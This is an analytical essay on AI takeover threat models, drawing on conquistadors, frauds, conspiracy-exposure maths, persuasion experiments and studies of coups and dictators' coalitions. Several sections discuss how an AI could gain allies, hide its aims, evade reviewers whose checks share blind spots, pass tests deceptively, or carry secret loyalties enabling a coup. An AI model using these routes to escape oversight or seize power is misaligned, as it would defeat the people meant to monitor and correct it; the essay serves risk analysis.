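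On 23 June 1757 Clive met the nawab's army of about 50,000 at Plassey with about 3,000 men, more than two-thirds of them Indian. Mir Jafar and his fellow plotters kept most of the nawab's army out of the fighting. The nawab fled, and Clive lost about 20 men. The company owed its victory more to its deal with the plotters than to combat. Nick Robins's history of the company puts its immediate gain at £2.5 million and Clive's own at £234,000. In 1765, after another war, the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

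The table compares the sizes of the opposing sides in these battles. The first ratio counts only Europeans against the opposing army, and the second counts everyone on the European side. The numbers are rough because they come largely from the winners, who had reasons to exaggerate.

| Battle | Europeans | Opponents per European | Opponents per person on the European side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malacca, 1511 | about 900 | about 22 | about 17 |
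| Tenochtitlan, 1521 | about 1,000 | 80 to 300 | 0.4 to 4 |
| Cajamarca, 1532 | 168 | about 480 | about 480 |
| Cuzco, 1536–37 | 196 | about 510 | about 140 |
| Plassey, 1757 | about 900 | about 55 | about 17 |

At Tenochtitlan the two sides were roughly even once we count the allies. At Cajamarca and Plassey the odds look extreme because most of the larger army did not fight. Small forces did hold out at Cuzco and win at Malacca against determined opponents, but each fight was over a single city.

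### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo was arguing against a simple picture of AI takeover, which he described in a talk that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. In this picture, an AI will first appear in a laboratory with hardly any money or other resources. To take over, it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined, and only godlike intelligence or technology could achieve that.

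The conquistadors began with a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded, and fought among themselves. Kokotajlo thinks their technology was better than their opponents' but not overwhelmingly so, and he doubts that it was enough for them to win. He thinks 500 local warriors given Cortés's equipment and trained to use it would probably not have conquered Mexico.

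He suggests that the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic cunning, which came from experience. The Spanish had already conquered Caribbean islands, and Pizarro questioned Cortés before setting out, whereas the Incas had heard nothing about the fall of the Aztecs.

Kokotajlo describes takeover as a diplomatic process in which a newcomer persuades more and more people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the newcomer never has to fight everyone at once. A force that doubled with each victory would be about a thousand times larger after ten victories. In this model, the extent of the final conquest depends less on the size of the first advantage than on whether it was enough to start the process.

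Part of Kokotajlo's argument is that a conqueror doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else combined, and simple arithmetic shows that this is right. Suppose two rivals have strengths of 100 and 95, and the stronger side always wins. A newcomer with a strength of 6 can decide the war by joining the weaker side, although it has only 3% of the total strength.

But the newcomer then has to gain control over an ally with a strength of 95, and there is no reason in the arithmetic to expect it to succeed. In Mexico this second step took decades. Similarly, an AI that helped one country defeat another would have won a war but not yet taken over.

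The historians also give the conquerors less credit for cunning than Kokotajlo does. Only the Tlaxcalans could offer Cortés an alliance in 1519, because they were winning. Cañizares-Esguerra reports Restall's view that Cortés was mediocre before he reached Mexico and led incompetently afterwards in Honduras and California. The historian Stefan Rinke credits him with charisma and a talent for organising, but considers him typical of the minor nobles who came to the Americas. If he did badly later, without Tlaxcala to help him, his circumstances probably mattered more than his cunning.

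Kokotajlo denies that he picked unusual cases. He knew only about Cortés and Pizarro at first, predicted that other conquerors of the period would fit the pattern, and then found Albuquerque. This is some evidence of a pattern, but he was looking for successes. When a listener asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas without finding much and then starved. Experienced men also failed. Pedro de Alvarado, Cortés's former lieutenant, tried to seize the northern part of the Inca Empire in 1534, lost many of his people in the Andean snow and went back to Guatemala.

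### The objection from disease

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, objected that the conquerors won mainly because of disease. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles or influenza, which eventually killed most of them. Barnett pointed out that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had weapons no better than those of the Aztecs. Africans already had immunity to the diseases that Europeans carried. If Barnett is right, these conquests are better evidence of the danger of an AI that creates pandemics than of what modest advantages can achieve.

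Kokotajlo gave three replies. First, no epidemic helped Albuquerque. Second, even if disease had destroyed 90% of the opponents' strength, a force that had been 10,000 times smaller would still have been 1,000 times smaller. Barnett answered that a society which loses 90% of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command breaks down. Kokotajlo's third reply was that smallpox reached central Mexico only in 1520, and that it also killed Cortés's allies, including Maxixcatl, the Tlaxcalan king who had favoured the alliance.

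Albuquerque captured ports with a small force and without the help of an epidemic, but European powers did not conquer large inland states in India until the eighteenth century. We would expect this if a small force needed the help of disease to conquer an empire but not to take a harbour, so the case weakens Barnett's objection less than Kokotajlo thought.

Kokotajlo then published *predictions questions about conquistadors* (2020), before reading any long history of the conquests. It listed what he expected to find and how confident he was. He was 80% sure he would conclude that Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease. After reading, he thought the chance was certainly above 10% and possibly above 50%, because Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. He had briefly added a caveat that such conquests require "times of chaos & disruption",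 but withdrew it after reading more.

Kokotajlo graded his predictions against William Prescott's history of the conquest of Mexico, published in 1843. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books that move away from Prescott's account, in which a few brave and resourceful Europeans do nearly everything that matters. If Restall is right about Moctezuma, Cortés never ruled Mexico before the smallpox epidemic. Kokotajlo's estimate therefore rests on the part of the story that recent historians doubt most.

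However, recent scholarship doesn't support Barnett either. The books Dyck reviews treat alliances as central and reject popular explanations based on technology and disease, in Guatemala and Peru as well as in Mexico. Tlaxcala allied with the Spanish before any smallpox arrived. Restall does think disease helped, according to HistoryNet's review of his book, and he lists it with starvation among the things that wore down Tenochtitlan's defenders. Barnett's case is strongest for Peru, where an epidemic probably set off the war that divided the Incas.

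Disease may have mattered most after the victories. In 1521 Tlaxcala and Texcoco had far more soldiers than Cortés, and might have driven the Spaniards out if they had acted together. Over the following decades, epidemics killed most of their people while settlers kept arriving from Spain. Kokotajlo himself wondered whether this allowed the Spaniards to betray their allies and dominate the region. If so, the Spaniards could win the war with cunning and steel weapons, but needed the epidemics to keep control permanently.

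### How far apart the weapons were

Another objection is that Kokotajlo underestimates the gap in technology. He thought the Aztecs and the Spanish were fairly similar on paper, and described both as medieval, feudal civilisations. ACOUP's *Collections* (2021), a series on Devereaux's history blog, puts Native American armies thousands of years behind those of farming societies in Europe, Asia and Africa. The important differences were old ones, such as iron, horses and dense, disciplined formations. Devereaux thinks a Roman or Han Chinese army from fifteen centuries earlier would have had many of the same advantages, if it could have crossed the ocean. He thinks whichever of these societies first landed an army in the Americas was very likely to conquer them.

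This weakens an important part of Kokotajlo's argument. If the gap was that large, the conquests show what a huge advantage in weapons can do, and an AI might need a comparable advantage. Kokotajlo accepted that technology was the main factor, but still thought the conquerors' cunning was necessary. After reading Prescott, he ranked horses first, then steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He added that the small warships Cortés had built for the lake around Tenochtitlan might belong near the top.

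The fighting at Tlaxcala counts against the strongest version of Devereaux's claim. Cortés was losing there even though he had iron, horses, guns and disciplined men. Many Spaniards later gave up metal armour for the quilted cotton that local soldiers wore. Dyck reports that in Peru the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. The technology made each Spaniard very dangerous, but 300 of them still needed allies or surprise to win.

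Both views can be right on different timescales. Spain would probably have conquered Mexico eventually, because it could have kept sending ships until an expedition succeeded, but the success of any one expedition depended on local politics. Like Spain, an AI developer could try many times, but a single AI that tried to seize power and failed might not get another chance.

### What stopped the conquerors

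None of these men kept the power he had won. In 1522 the Spanish crown made Cortés governor of the conquered territory, which it called New Spain, but it sent officials to watch him. A royal judge suspended him from office in 1526. Three years later the king gave him a noble title and enormous estates, but no longer let him govern. A viceroy arrived in 1535. Cortés was still petitioning the court when he died in Spain in 1547.

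Cortés defeated the governor of Cuba's soldiers in 1520, but he did not fight the king. His followers wanted land, titles and the labour of indigenous people, and only the crown could secure their claims. New men, horses and weapons also came across the ocean from ports the crown controlled.

Pizarro fell out with his partner, Diego de Almagro, over who should have Cuzco. Pizarro's brother Hernando had Almagro executed in 1538, and Almagro's supporters killed Pizarro in his house in Lima three years later. Another brother, Gonzalo, then led a revolt against the crown and for a time controlled Peru. The king sent a priest, Pedro de la Gasca, with almost no soldiers but with authority to issue pardons. Gonzalo had the stronger army, but when the two sides met in 1548, most of his men decided that the king would win and went over to la Gasca. Gonzalo was executed the next day.

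Albuquerque's rivals at court persuaded the king to replace him in 1515, and he died at sea the same year, soon after hearing the news. Portugal had little more than a million people, so it could not have garrisoned India even if Albuquerque had won more battles. Clive went home rich, and in 1773 the House of Commons investigated how he had made his fortune.

In each case a distant state supplied men, ships and a claim to authority, and could withdraw its support. Even Cortés, whose expedition was illegal, presented himself as the envoy of a great king. Kokotajlo allows that claiming to represent a king may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro their first audiences. No state could recall an AI acting for itself, but the AI would also have no state to send reinforcements or make its promises credible. A head of government who used AI to seize power would already have a state and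 its legitimacy.

These conquests were also regional. The Incas could not help the Aztecs because they did not know the Aztecs existed. Growing from one victory to the next works best when news travels slowly. Anyone trying to conquer the whole world would eventually face opponents who had watched the earlier victories, as Napoleon did when the other European powers formed coalitions against him.

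### Which of these conditions an AI could meet

Divided opponents are the easiest condition for an AI to meet, because governments already compete with one another, as do AI companies. An AI might also find allies without revealing any ambition of its own. Kokotajlo suggests picturing a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers even though humans as a whole never fought machines.

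An AI would find it much harder to take people by surprise. Atahualpa had never heard of foreigners kidnapping an emperor, but people have been writing about AI takeover for decades. Developers test their models for signs of it, and the AI runs on machines that people own and can monitor. Advance warning can change the outcome. In 1853 Japan's government knew from the Dutch that an American naval squadron was coming to force the country open. The shogun stayed well away from the American commander. Japan had to sign unequal treaties, but it kept its independence and built a modern army and navy within a few decades.

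But a general warning doesn't protect people against every method. Aztec commanders had excellent reports of Cortés's movements from his landing onward, but they learned what cavalry and cannon could do mainly by losing battles. An AI that found a new way to break into computer systems could surprise people who had expected some kind of attack for years.

It is harder to say whether AI or people would have the advantage in experience. An AI can draw on the history of every recorded conquest, while people have never faced an opponent like it. But no AI has experience of taking over a country, and people can study the models, test them with staged opportunities to misbehave and learn from each failed attempt. The Aztecs had no such chance to study Cortés before he arrived. People keep this advantage only as long as the models behave in tests as they would if they had a real opportunity to take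 over.

An AI would probably find allies even in a world that was on guard against it. The Tlaxcalans knew the Spaniards were dangerous, having just spent days fighting them, but joined them anyway because the Aztecs were the more urgent threat and the Spaniards offered a way to beat them. A government losing a war or an arms race could make the same choice about a powerful AI, even if it believed every warning about what the AI might do later.

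## Fraud, persuasion and the difficulty of keeping secrets

Cortés and Clive could use soldiers when their bargains failed, but a fraudster's power depends entirely on other people's false beliefs. Fraud is therefore the best test of how much power someone can gain by misleading people, and how long they can keep it.

### Four successful deceivers

In 1604 a young man in Poland was claiming to be Dmitry, the youngest son of Ivan the Terrible, and therefore the rightful tsar of Russia. The real Dmitry had died in 1591, aged eight. Most historians think the pretender was a runaway monk called Grigory Otrepyev. A Polish nobleman, Jerzy Mniszech, helped him raise a few thousand men in return for promises of money, land and marriage to his daughter Marina. The invasion went badly at first, but years of famine had turned many Russians against their tsar, Boris Godunov. Godunov died suddenly in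 April 1605, much of his army changed sides, and the pretender entered Moscow in June. Dmitry's mother then declared that the pretender was her son.

Nobody knows how many people were in on the lie, and some historians think the pretender believed it himself. Vasily Shuisky had good reason not to believe it, because he had led the official inquiry into the real Dmitry's death. In the first weeks of the reign he began telling people that the new tsar was an impostor, and the tsar had him condemned to death but then spared him. The accusation became dangerous to the tsar only when the nobles who had wanted the Godunovs gone no longer needed him. In May 1606 the tsar married Marina, and her Polish guests offended much of Moscow. Nine days later Shuisky's supporters stormed the palace and killed the tsar. Another man soon claimed to be Dmitry, and Marina recognised him as her husband.

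The Swedish industrialist Ivar Kreuger lent governments money in the 1920s in return for monopolies on the sale or manufacture of matches. He lent nearly $400 million to more than a dozen countries, including $125 million to Germany, and came to control between two-thirds and three-quarters of the world's match production. Investors trusted him because he owned real factories, paid high dividends and did business with heads of government. But he paid the dividends partly out of newly raised capital and hid the shortfall in profits among hundreds of subsidiaries. A few assistants saw parts of this, but apparently only Kreuger understood the whole. He also forged Italian government bonds and signed the officials' names himself.

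After the crash of 1929, Kreuger struggled to raise new money. The American company ITT had agreed to buy a large stake in his telephone firm, Ericsson, but its auditors found that much of Ericsson's cash was missing, and ITT demanded its $11 million back. Kreuger died of a gunshot wound in Paris in March 1932, and the police judged his death a suicide. His German match monopoly lasted until 1983. He had paid for it with a real loan, and it did not depend on anyone believing his accounts.

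Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, reported steady returns of about 10% a year for decades. He turned some investors away, which made his fund seem exclusive. He was not investing his clients' money, and he paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits. Several employees forged the trading records. Courts convicted about 15 people, including Madoff, though not all of them knew that the trades were imaginary. The scheme ended in December 2008, when clients frightened by the financial crisis asked to withdraw about $7 billion, which he did not have. He confessed to his sons, who reported him. His clients' statements showed about $65 billion, but their actual losses were closer to $20 billion.

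Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. Famous athletes advertised it, he gave generously to politicians and charities, and by early 2022 investors valued it at $32 billion. Meanwhile his trading firm, Alameda Research, was spending about $8 billion of FTX customers' deposits. Four people seem to have known this: Bankman-Fried and three close colleagues, two of whom had worked on the code that exempted Alameda from the exchange's normal limits. In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, and a rival exchange said it would sell its FTX digital tokens. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX went bankrupt nine days after the article. All three colleagues pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

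By deceiving people, one of these men gained a throne and another gained most of a world industry. But all of them needed the people around them to keep believing, or to keep pretending to believe.

### Why frauds run out

Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Suppose such a scheme has spent its original cash and earns nothing. It owes its customers a total of B according to their statements, and it promises a yearly return of r. Each year the customers withdraw a share w of their balances, so the operator has to find wB in new deposits. Those deposits are new debts, which exactly replace the ones he has just paid off, and he still has to credit everyone with the promised return:

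next year's balances = B − wB + wB + rB = (1 + r)B

The debts therefore grow at the promised rate, and the new money must grow as fast. At 10% a year, an operator who needs $10 million of new deposits now will need $67 million a year in 20 years and almost $1.2 billion a year in 50. Charles Ponzi, who gave the scheme its name, offered in 1920 to double investors' money in 90 days. At that rate, he would have needed about a million times as much new money within five years. His scheme lasted less than a year. Madoff's lasted for decades, partly because its returns were modest.

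The calculation also assumes that customers withdraw the same share every year. In 2008 and 2022 that share jumped, and the money ran out within weeks or days.

Independent auditors can end a fraud sooner. Madoff's auditor was a firm with one active accountant, who did not check the accounts. The auditors who caught Kreuger worked for ITT rather than for him. Accomplices are also a danger to the fraudster, because each can hope for a lighter sentence by testifying against the others, as Bankman-Fried's colleagues did.

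An AI seeking power could make money through profitable work instead of a Ponzi scheme, and an audit of its accounts would then find nothing wrong. It would still have to hide its intentions, as Kreuger hid his losses, from people who might inspect it or from accomplices who might talk.

### How long people can keep a secret

The physicist Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can hide something. He wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. In his model, any insider can expose the secret, on purpose or by accident. If N insiders each have a probability p of doing so in a given year, the chance of exposure within t years is:

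L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme in 2013, after about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as insiders and assumed the chance of exposure had reached one-half by then, which gives a p of 4.09 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, gave 4.20 in a million. A scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI gave 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest estimate, to be generous to the conspirators. The table applies the lowest and highest estimates to a secret that has to last ten years.

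| Insiders | Chance of exposure, lowest p | Chance of exposure, highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 96.5% | over 99.9% |

For a thousand insiders, the result depends almost entirely on which scandal one uses to estimate p. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes could study only secrets that had come out, and nobody knows how many never did. This would make his estimates of p too high. But counting an agency's whole staff as insiders makes them too low. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, suggests that only hundreds or even tens of people may have been involved in PRISM. If the true number was 300, p is a hundred times larger, and 1,000 insiders are as likely to be exposed as 100,000 are in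 the table's middle column.

Hagen also repeats an objection by the philosopher M Dentith, who argues that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Snowden discovered a programme that others had set up, and the Tuskegee researchers had been publishing their results in medical journals all along. A leak may also change nothing. The analyst Harry Markopolos worked out that Madoff's returns were impossible and repeatedly warned the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, from 2000 onwards, but it investigated Madoff and missed the fraud.

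Grimes also made a mathematical mistake when he considered secrets whose keepers gradually die. His graphs showed the total chance of exposure falling over time, but a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. A reader signing as nmrqip pointed this out on the journal's website in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016). The editor replied that the mistake did not affect results for a constant number of insiders. Grimes used a corrected method for cases where the number changes in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

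Even the version for constant numbers has a flaw, because its answer depends on the unit of time. In 2016 Grimes calculated that 714,000 drug company employees hiding a cure for cancer would take 3.17 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. In 2021 his estimate for 887,000 drug company employees was only 45 weeks, using essentially the same p. The estimate fell mainly because he had switched from years to weeks, and the formula allows at most one expected leak per unit of time. The extra people explain little of the difference. For small groups the choice of unit hardly matters, and the risk is roughly p × N × t, so halving either the number of insiders or the time they must stay silent halves the risk.

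### How well models persuade

Most experiments on AI persuasion ask people how far they agree with a political statement, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. Researchers then compare their answers with those of people whom nobody tried to persuade. An effect of 10 percentage points means that average agreement ended up 10 points higher than in the comparison group, not that a tenth of the people changed sides.

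Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults, for nine minutes on average, about one of 707 political issues. The best ordinary model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted people's views by almost 12 points. In a follow-up with an earlier version of GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

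Using ten times as much computing power to train a model made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Later training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. Telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most convincing. With its help, a model small enough to run on a laptop did as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

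The most persuasive combination of methods would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, but about 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive.

Voters' preferences between candidates may be harder to shift. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the Washington think tank AEI, describes a 2025 *Nature* study of more than 2,000 Americans. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the average effect of political advertisements in the previous two elections. The effects were larger when the researchers repeated the experiment during elections in Canada and Poland. However, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia cautions that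 the results may not carry over to real campaigns.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are better at persuasion than the most skilled people. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Their human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. The models still beat them by 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, and still lost by 4.1 points.

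The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to the debaters' speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that their advantage came from offering more arguments in the same conversation, rather than from any special insight into people's minds. Typing speed would matter less in a face-to-face meeting.

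### From agreement to obedience

In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A shift of 1.9 points might matter in a close election, but a ruler needs far more than a slight increase in support for a policy.

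Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to do things such as sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the second of two studies, a conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. But the methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and most of the effect on behaviour came from people who already supported the cause. This suggests AI may be better at mobilising a leader's sympathisers than at creating new ones.

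Signing a petition requires almost no sacrifice. In the experiments with expert persuaders, models also raised about 21 pence per person for charity out of a £1 bonus, against about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, they detected no effect from the earlier conversation. Madoff's clients gave him their life savings and left the money with him for years. They had known him or his friends for a long time, and their account statements and withdrawals kept making him seem reliable. No experiment has tested whether an AI can build that kind of trust, or whether people who trusted it would follow orders that put them in danger.

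The existing results may understate what repeated contact could do. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and someone who has had good advice from an assistant for years is likely to trust it more than a stranger. In their paper on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies that supply the models could gain power, because they can decide which positions the models argue for. That would help an executive trying to seize power more than an escaped AI, which would have to find an audience. But people can stop listening or hear the other side, and an opponent may have an equally persuasive AI.

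### Whether an AI could keep a secret better

AI could reduce both the number of insiders and the time they have to stay silent. If a plot needs 1,000 people for ten years, the chance of exposure is 89% with the higher estimate of p. If copies of a model did nearly all the work and only ten people had to know, that chance would fall to about 2%. Keeping all 1,000 people but finishing in a month would reduce it about as much. Hagen stresses that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they achieve their purpose, and a takeover would need it only until nobody could reverse the result.

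A human plotter might benefit most from AI, by needing fewer accomplices. Bankman-Fried needed colleagues to write code and manage Alameda, and their testimony helped to convict him. AI agents could now do much of that work. An agent has no prison sentence to shorten and no family to confide in, so it lacks the usual private reasons to confess. It might still refuse the work or report it, because developers try to train models to behave honestly.

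However, AI agents leave records that human conspirators can avoid. Two people can talk in a park, but everything an agent writes passes through a computer whose owner can store it. Suppose reviewers have a one-in-a-million chance of noticing any particular incriminating action. If the agents take m such actions, the chance that reviewers notice at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^m, which is 1% for 10,000 actions and 95% for 3 million. Holding millions of conversations at once therefore also increases the agents' risk of being caught.

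That calculation assumes that each check is independent, which may be badly wrong for AI. If the reviewers' software cannot recognise a certain trick, it may miss it every time. Grimes's formula has the same problem, because it assumes that insiders each decide separately whether to talk, whereas copies with the same weights are likely to respond alike. A situation that leads one copy to reveal a plan would probably work on many others, and developers can repeat a test thousands of times, which no detective can do with an interrogation. But if the model lies convincingly in that situation, repeating the test adds little.

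When the police catch one human conspirator, they still have to identify the rest. But proof that one copy of an AI model has been hiding its aims is good reason to suspect every copy, whether or not the copies had been working together. The model's owners could then shut them all down, provided they still controlled the computers.

The public can also use AI to check what an AI tells them. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (correlation 0.84). But people may not know when they need such help. In the later experiments with expert persuaders, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied. Checking facts also does not reveal what an AI intends to do. And a checker from the company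 that built the persuader might share its faults, so people would need models from other developers, much as ITT needed its own auditors to examine Kreuger's company.

Good evidence of a deception won't stop it unless someone is willing to act on it. Markopolos was right about Madoff eight years before the arrest, and Shuisky told people the truth about the tsar almost a year before they overthrew him. A company or government profiting from a deceptive AI might be just as slow to act, especially if shutting the AI down meant giving up an advantage over its rivals.

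## Why rulers need other people, and whether machines can replace them

A fraudster loses power when enough people stop believing him, and Hume's 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government* argued that much the same is true of rulers. Force is always on the side of the governed, Hume wrote, so governors "have nothing to support them but opinion". Some people obey because they think the government benefits them, and others because they think it has a right to rule. Hume applied this to tyrants as well. A Roman emperor could force his unarmed subjects to obey, but he still had to win over the guards he used to do it.

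In some societies the governed use that force routinely. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm proposed in 1993 that some hunter-gatherers do try to dominate others, and that bands stay equal because everyone else unites against them. Many scholars had previously considered hunter-gatherers naturally egalitarian. In the accounts Boehm collected from dozens of small societies, people mock a boastful hunter, ignore a leader who gives orders, or move camp without him. In extreme cases they kill him. Richard Lee, who lived among the !Kung of the Kalahari, recorded how one community ambushed a man who had killed repeatedly. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and then men and women stabbed the body so that everyone shared the responsibility.

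Hobbes's claim that the weakest can kill the strongest holds up well in a band of a few dozen people who carry similar weapons and can plot in private, but millions of subjects can't plan an ambush together. A ruler with a few thousand loyal soldiers can punish each group that rebels before others join it, so he most needs to keep those soldiers loyal.

### What a ruler has to pay

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues worked out what rulers must spend to keep those people's support. They call everyone with a say in choosing the ruler the selectorate. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. This coalition may be about half the voters in a democracy, or a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship.

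A simplified version of their model shows how the payments work. Suppose a ruler collects R = $1 billion a year and needs W supporters from a selectorate of S = 100,000 people. A challenger offers those supporters the whole billion for one year if they change sides. After that the challenger will also need only W supporters, and may pick new ones, so each defector has a W/S chance of staying on the payroll. Let r be the yearly payment to each supporter, and suppose people value a payment next year at δ = 0.9 times the same payment now. Staying loyal is then worth r/(1 − δ), and changing sides is worth R/W + (W/S) × δr/(1 − δ). To make loyalty worth at least as much, the ruler has to spend this share of his revenue on supporters:

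Wr / R = (1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S)

| Supporters needed | Share of revenue | Total paid | Paid to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0% | $100 million | $10 million |
| 1,000 | 10.1% | $101 million | $101,000 |
| 50,000 | 18.2% | $182 million | $3,640 |

The ruler keeps most of the money in every row because his supporters know that a new ruler might drop them. A supporter who defects is more likely to be dropped when the ruler needs only a small share of the selectorate.

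The size of the coalition also affects what a ruler buys. Suppose $182 million spent on roads and courts would be worth $5,000 to every person in the country. A ruler with 50,000 supporters should fund them, since dividing the money as cash would give each supporter only $3,640. A ruler with 1,000 supporters should hand out the cash, since each would get $182,000. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues used this reasoning to explain why democracies tend to provide more for people in general. But Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of the apparent statistical effect of coalition size disappears once researchers control properly for democracy.

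The top two rows of the table matter most for AI. Cutting the coalition from 1,000 people to 10 saves the ruler almost nothing, because a challenger can offer the whole treasury to whoever is left. Technology that lets a dictator manage with fewer soldiers therefore makes the remaining soldiers very rich. He can stop paying for loyalty only if technology replaces everyone whose change of sides would matter.

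### The danger from insiders

Dictators have good reason to worry about the people close to them. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), examined how 303 dictators lost power unconstitutionally after the Second World War. Insiders from the government or the security forces removed 205 of them, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. The count leaves out dictators who died naturally or left office by the rules, so it does not measure how likely dictators are to lose power in these ways.

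Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that leaders liberalise when a mass revolt is the greater danger and become more autocratic when they fear a coup by insiders.

Armies cause the worst version of the problem, because an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard killed the Roman emperor Pertinax, whom it was supposed to protect, and sold the throne to the highest bidder. The buyer, Didius Julianus, promised each guardsman 25,000 sesterces. He ruled for nine weeks. Many later rulers have split their forces into rival units that watch one another, which makes a coup harder but also makes the army worse at fighting. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argued in 2015 that the dilemma is less severe than it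 looks, because officers who overthrow a ruler during a war then have to fight the enemy themselves.

Rulers face a similar choice when they pick advisers. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled it in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). Suppose that three plots in ten are strong enough to succeed. An aide who stays loyal keeps a job worth 4. Joining a plot brings him 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An aide who cannot tell strong plots from weak ones expects only 0.3 × 10 = 3 from treason, so he stays loyal. An abler aide recognises the strong plots and joins only those. A nervous dictator may therefore prefer a mediocre aide, even though the dictator will govern worse with him.

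One of the two economists later used the model to explain recent events in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), but called it a "toy model" that cannot give precise forecasts. Gehlbach and two colleagues are extending it to cover cases where the aide stages a coup and becomes the ruler.

All of this depends on helpers having interests of their own. An AI aide that was both highly capable and reliably obedient could recognise that a plot against the ruler would succeed and still refuse to join it.

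### How AI could make helpers unnecessary

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group, or even one person, could seize a state using AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely to try, and describe three sources of risk.

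The most direct route is a workforce of machines that are openly loyal to one leader. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robot soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the leader's orders, but nobody settles which takes priority, so in some situations the robots obey illegal orders. No one has to be planning a coup when the robots arrive, because the leader can realize later that one has become possible.

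Loyalties could also be secret. The head of an AI company might tell its AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then build it into the one after that. Eventually the military might buy robots that serve the executive. Davidson and colleagues accept that this was out of reach in 2025, when researchers could train models to deceive but the deception was crude and easy to find. They also distinguish secret loyalty from a simple backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when given a particular rare input. A secretly loyal model would have to work out what would help its master in situations nobody had planned for.

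Finally, a few people might have exclusive use of AI far better than anyone else's. They could use it to design weapons in secret or hack robots the army already owned. They might not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stood aside. The political scientist Naunihal Singh has shown that most officers want to avoid fighting one another, so they join whichever side they expect to win. This is why plotters try to capture the broadcasting station, which can make them look like the winners. Exclusive AI could also help an elected leader gradually weaken courts and elections.

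A coup of this kind would give the plotters control of one country. Davidson and colleagues think it could lead to control of the rest of the world if that country were far enough ahead in AI, but that would be a further step, and other governments would have time to anticipate it.

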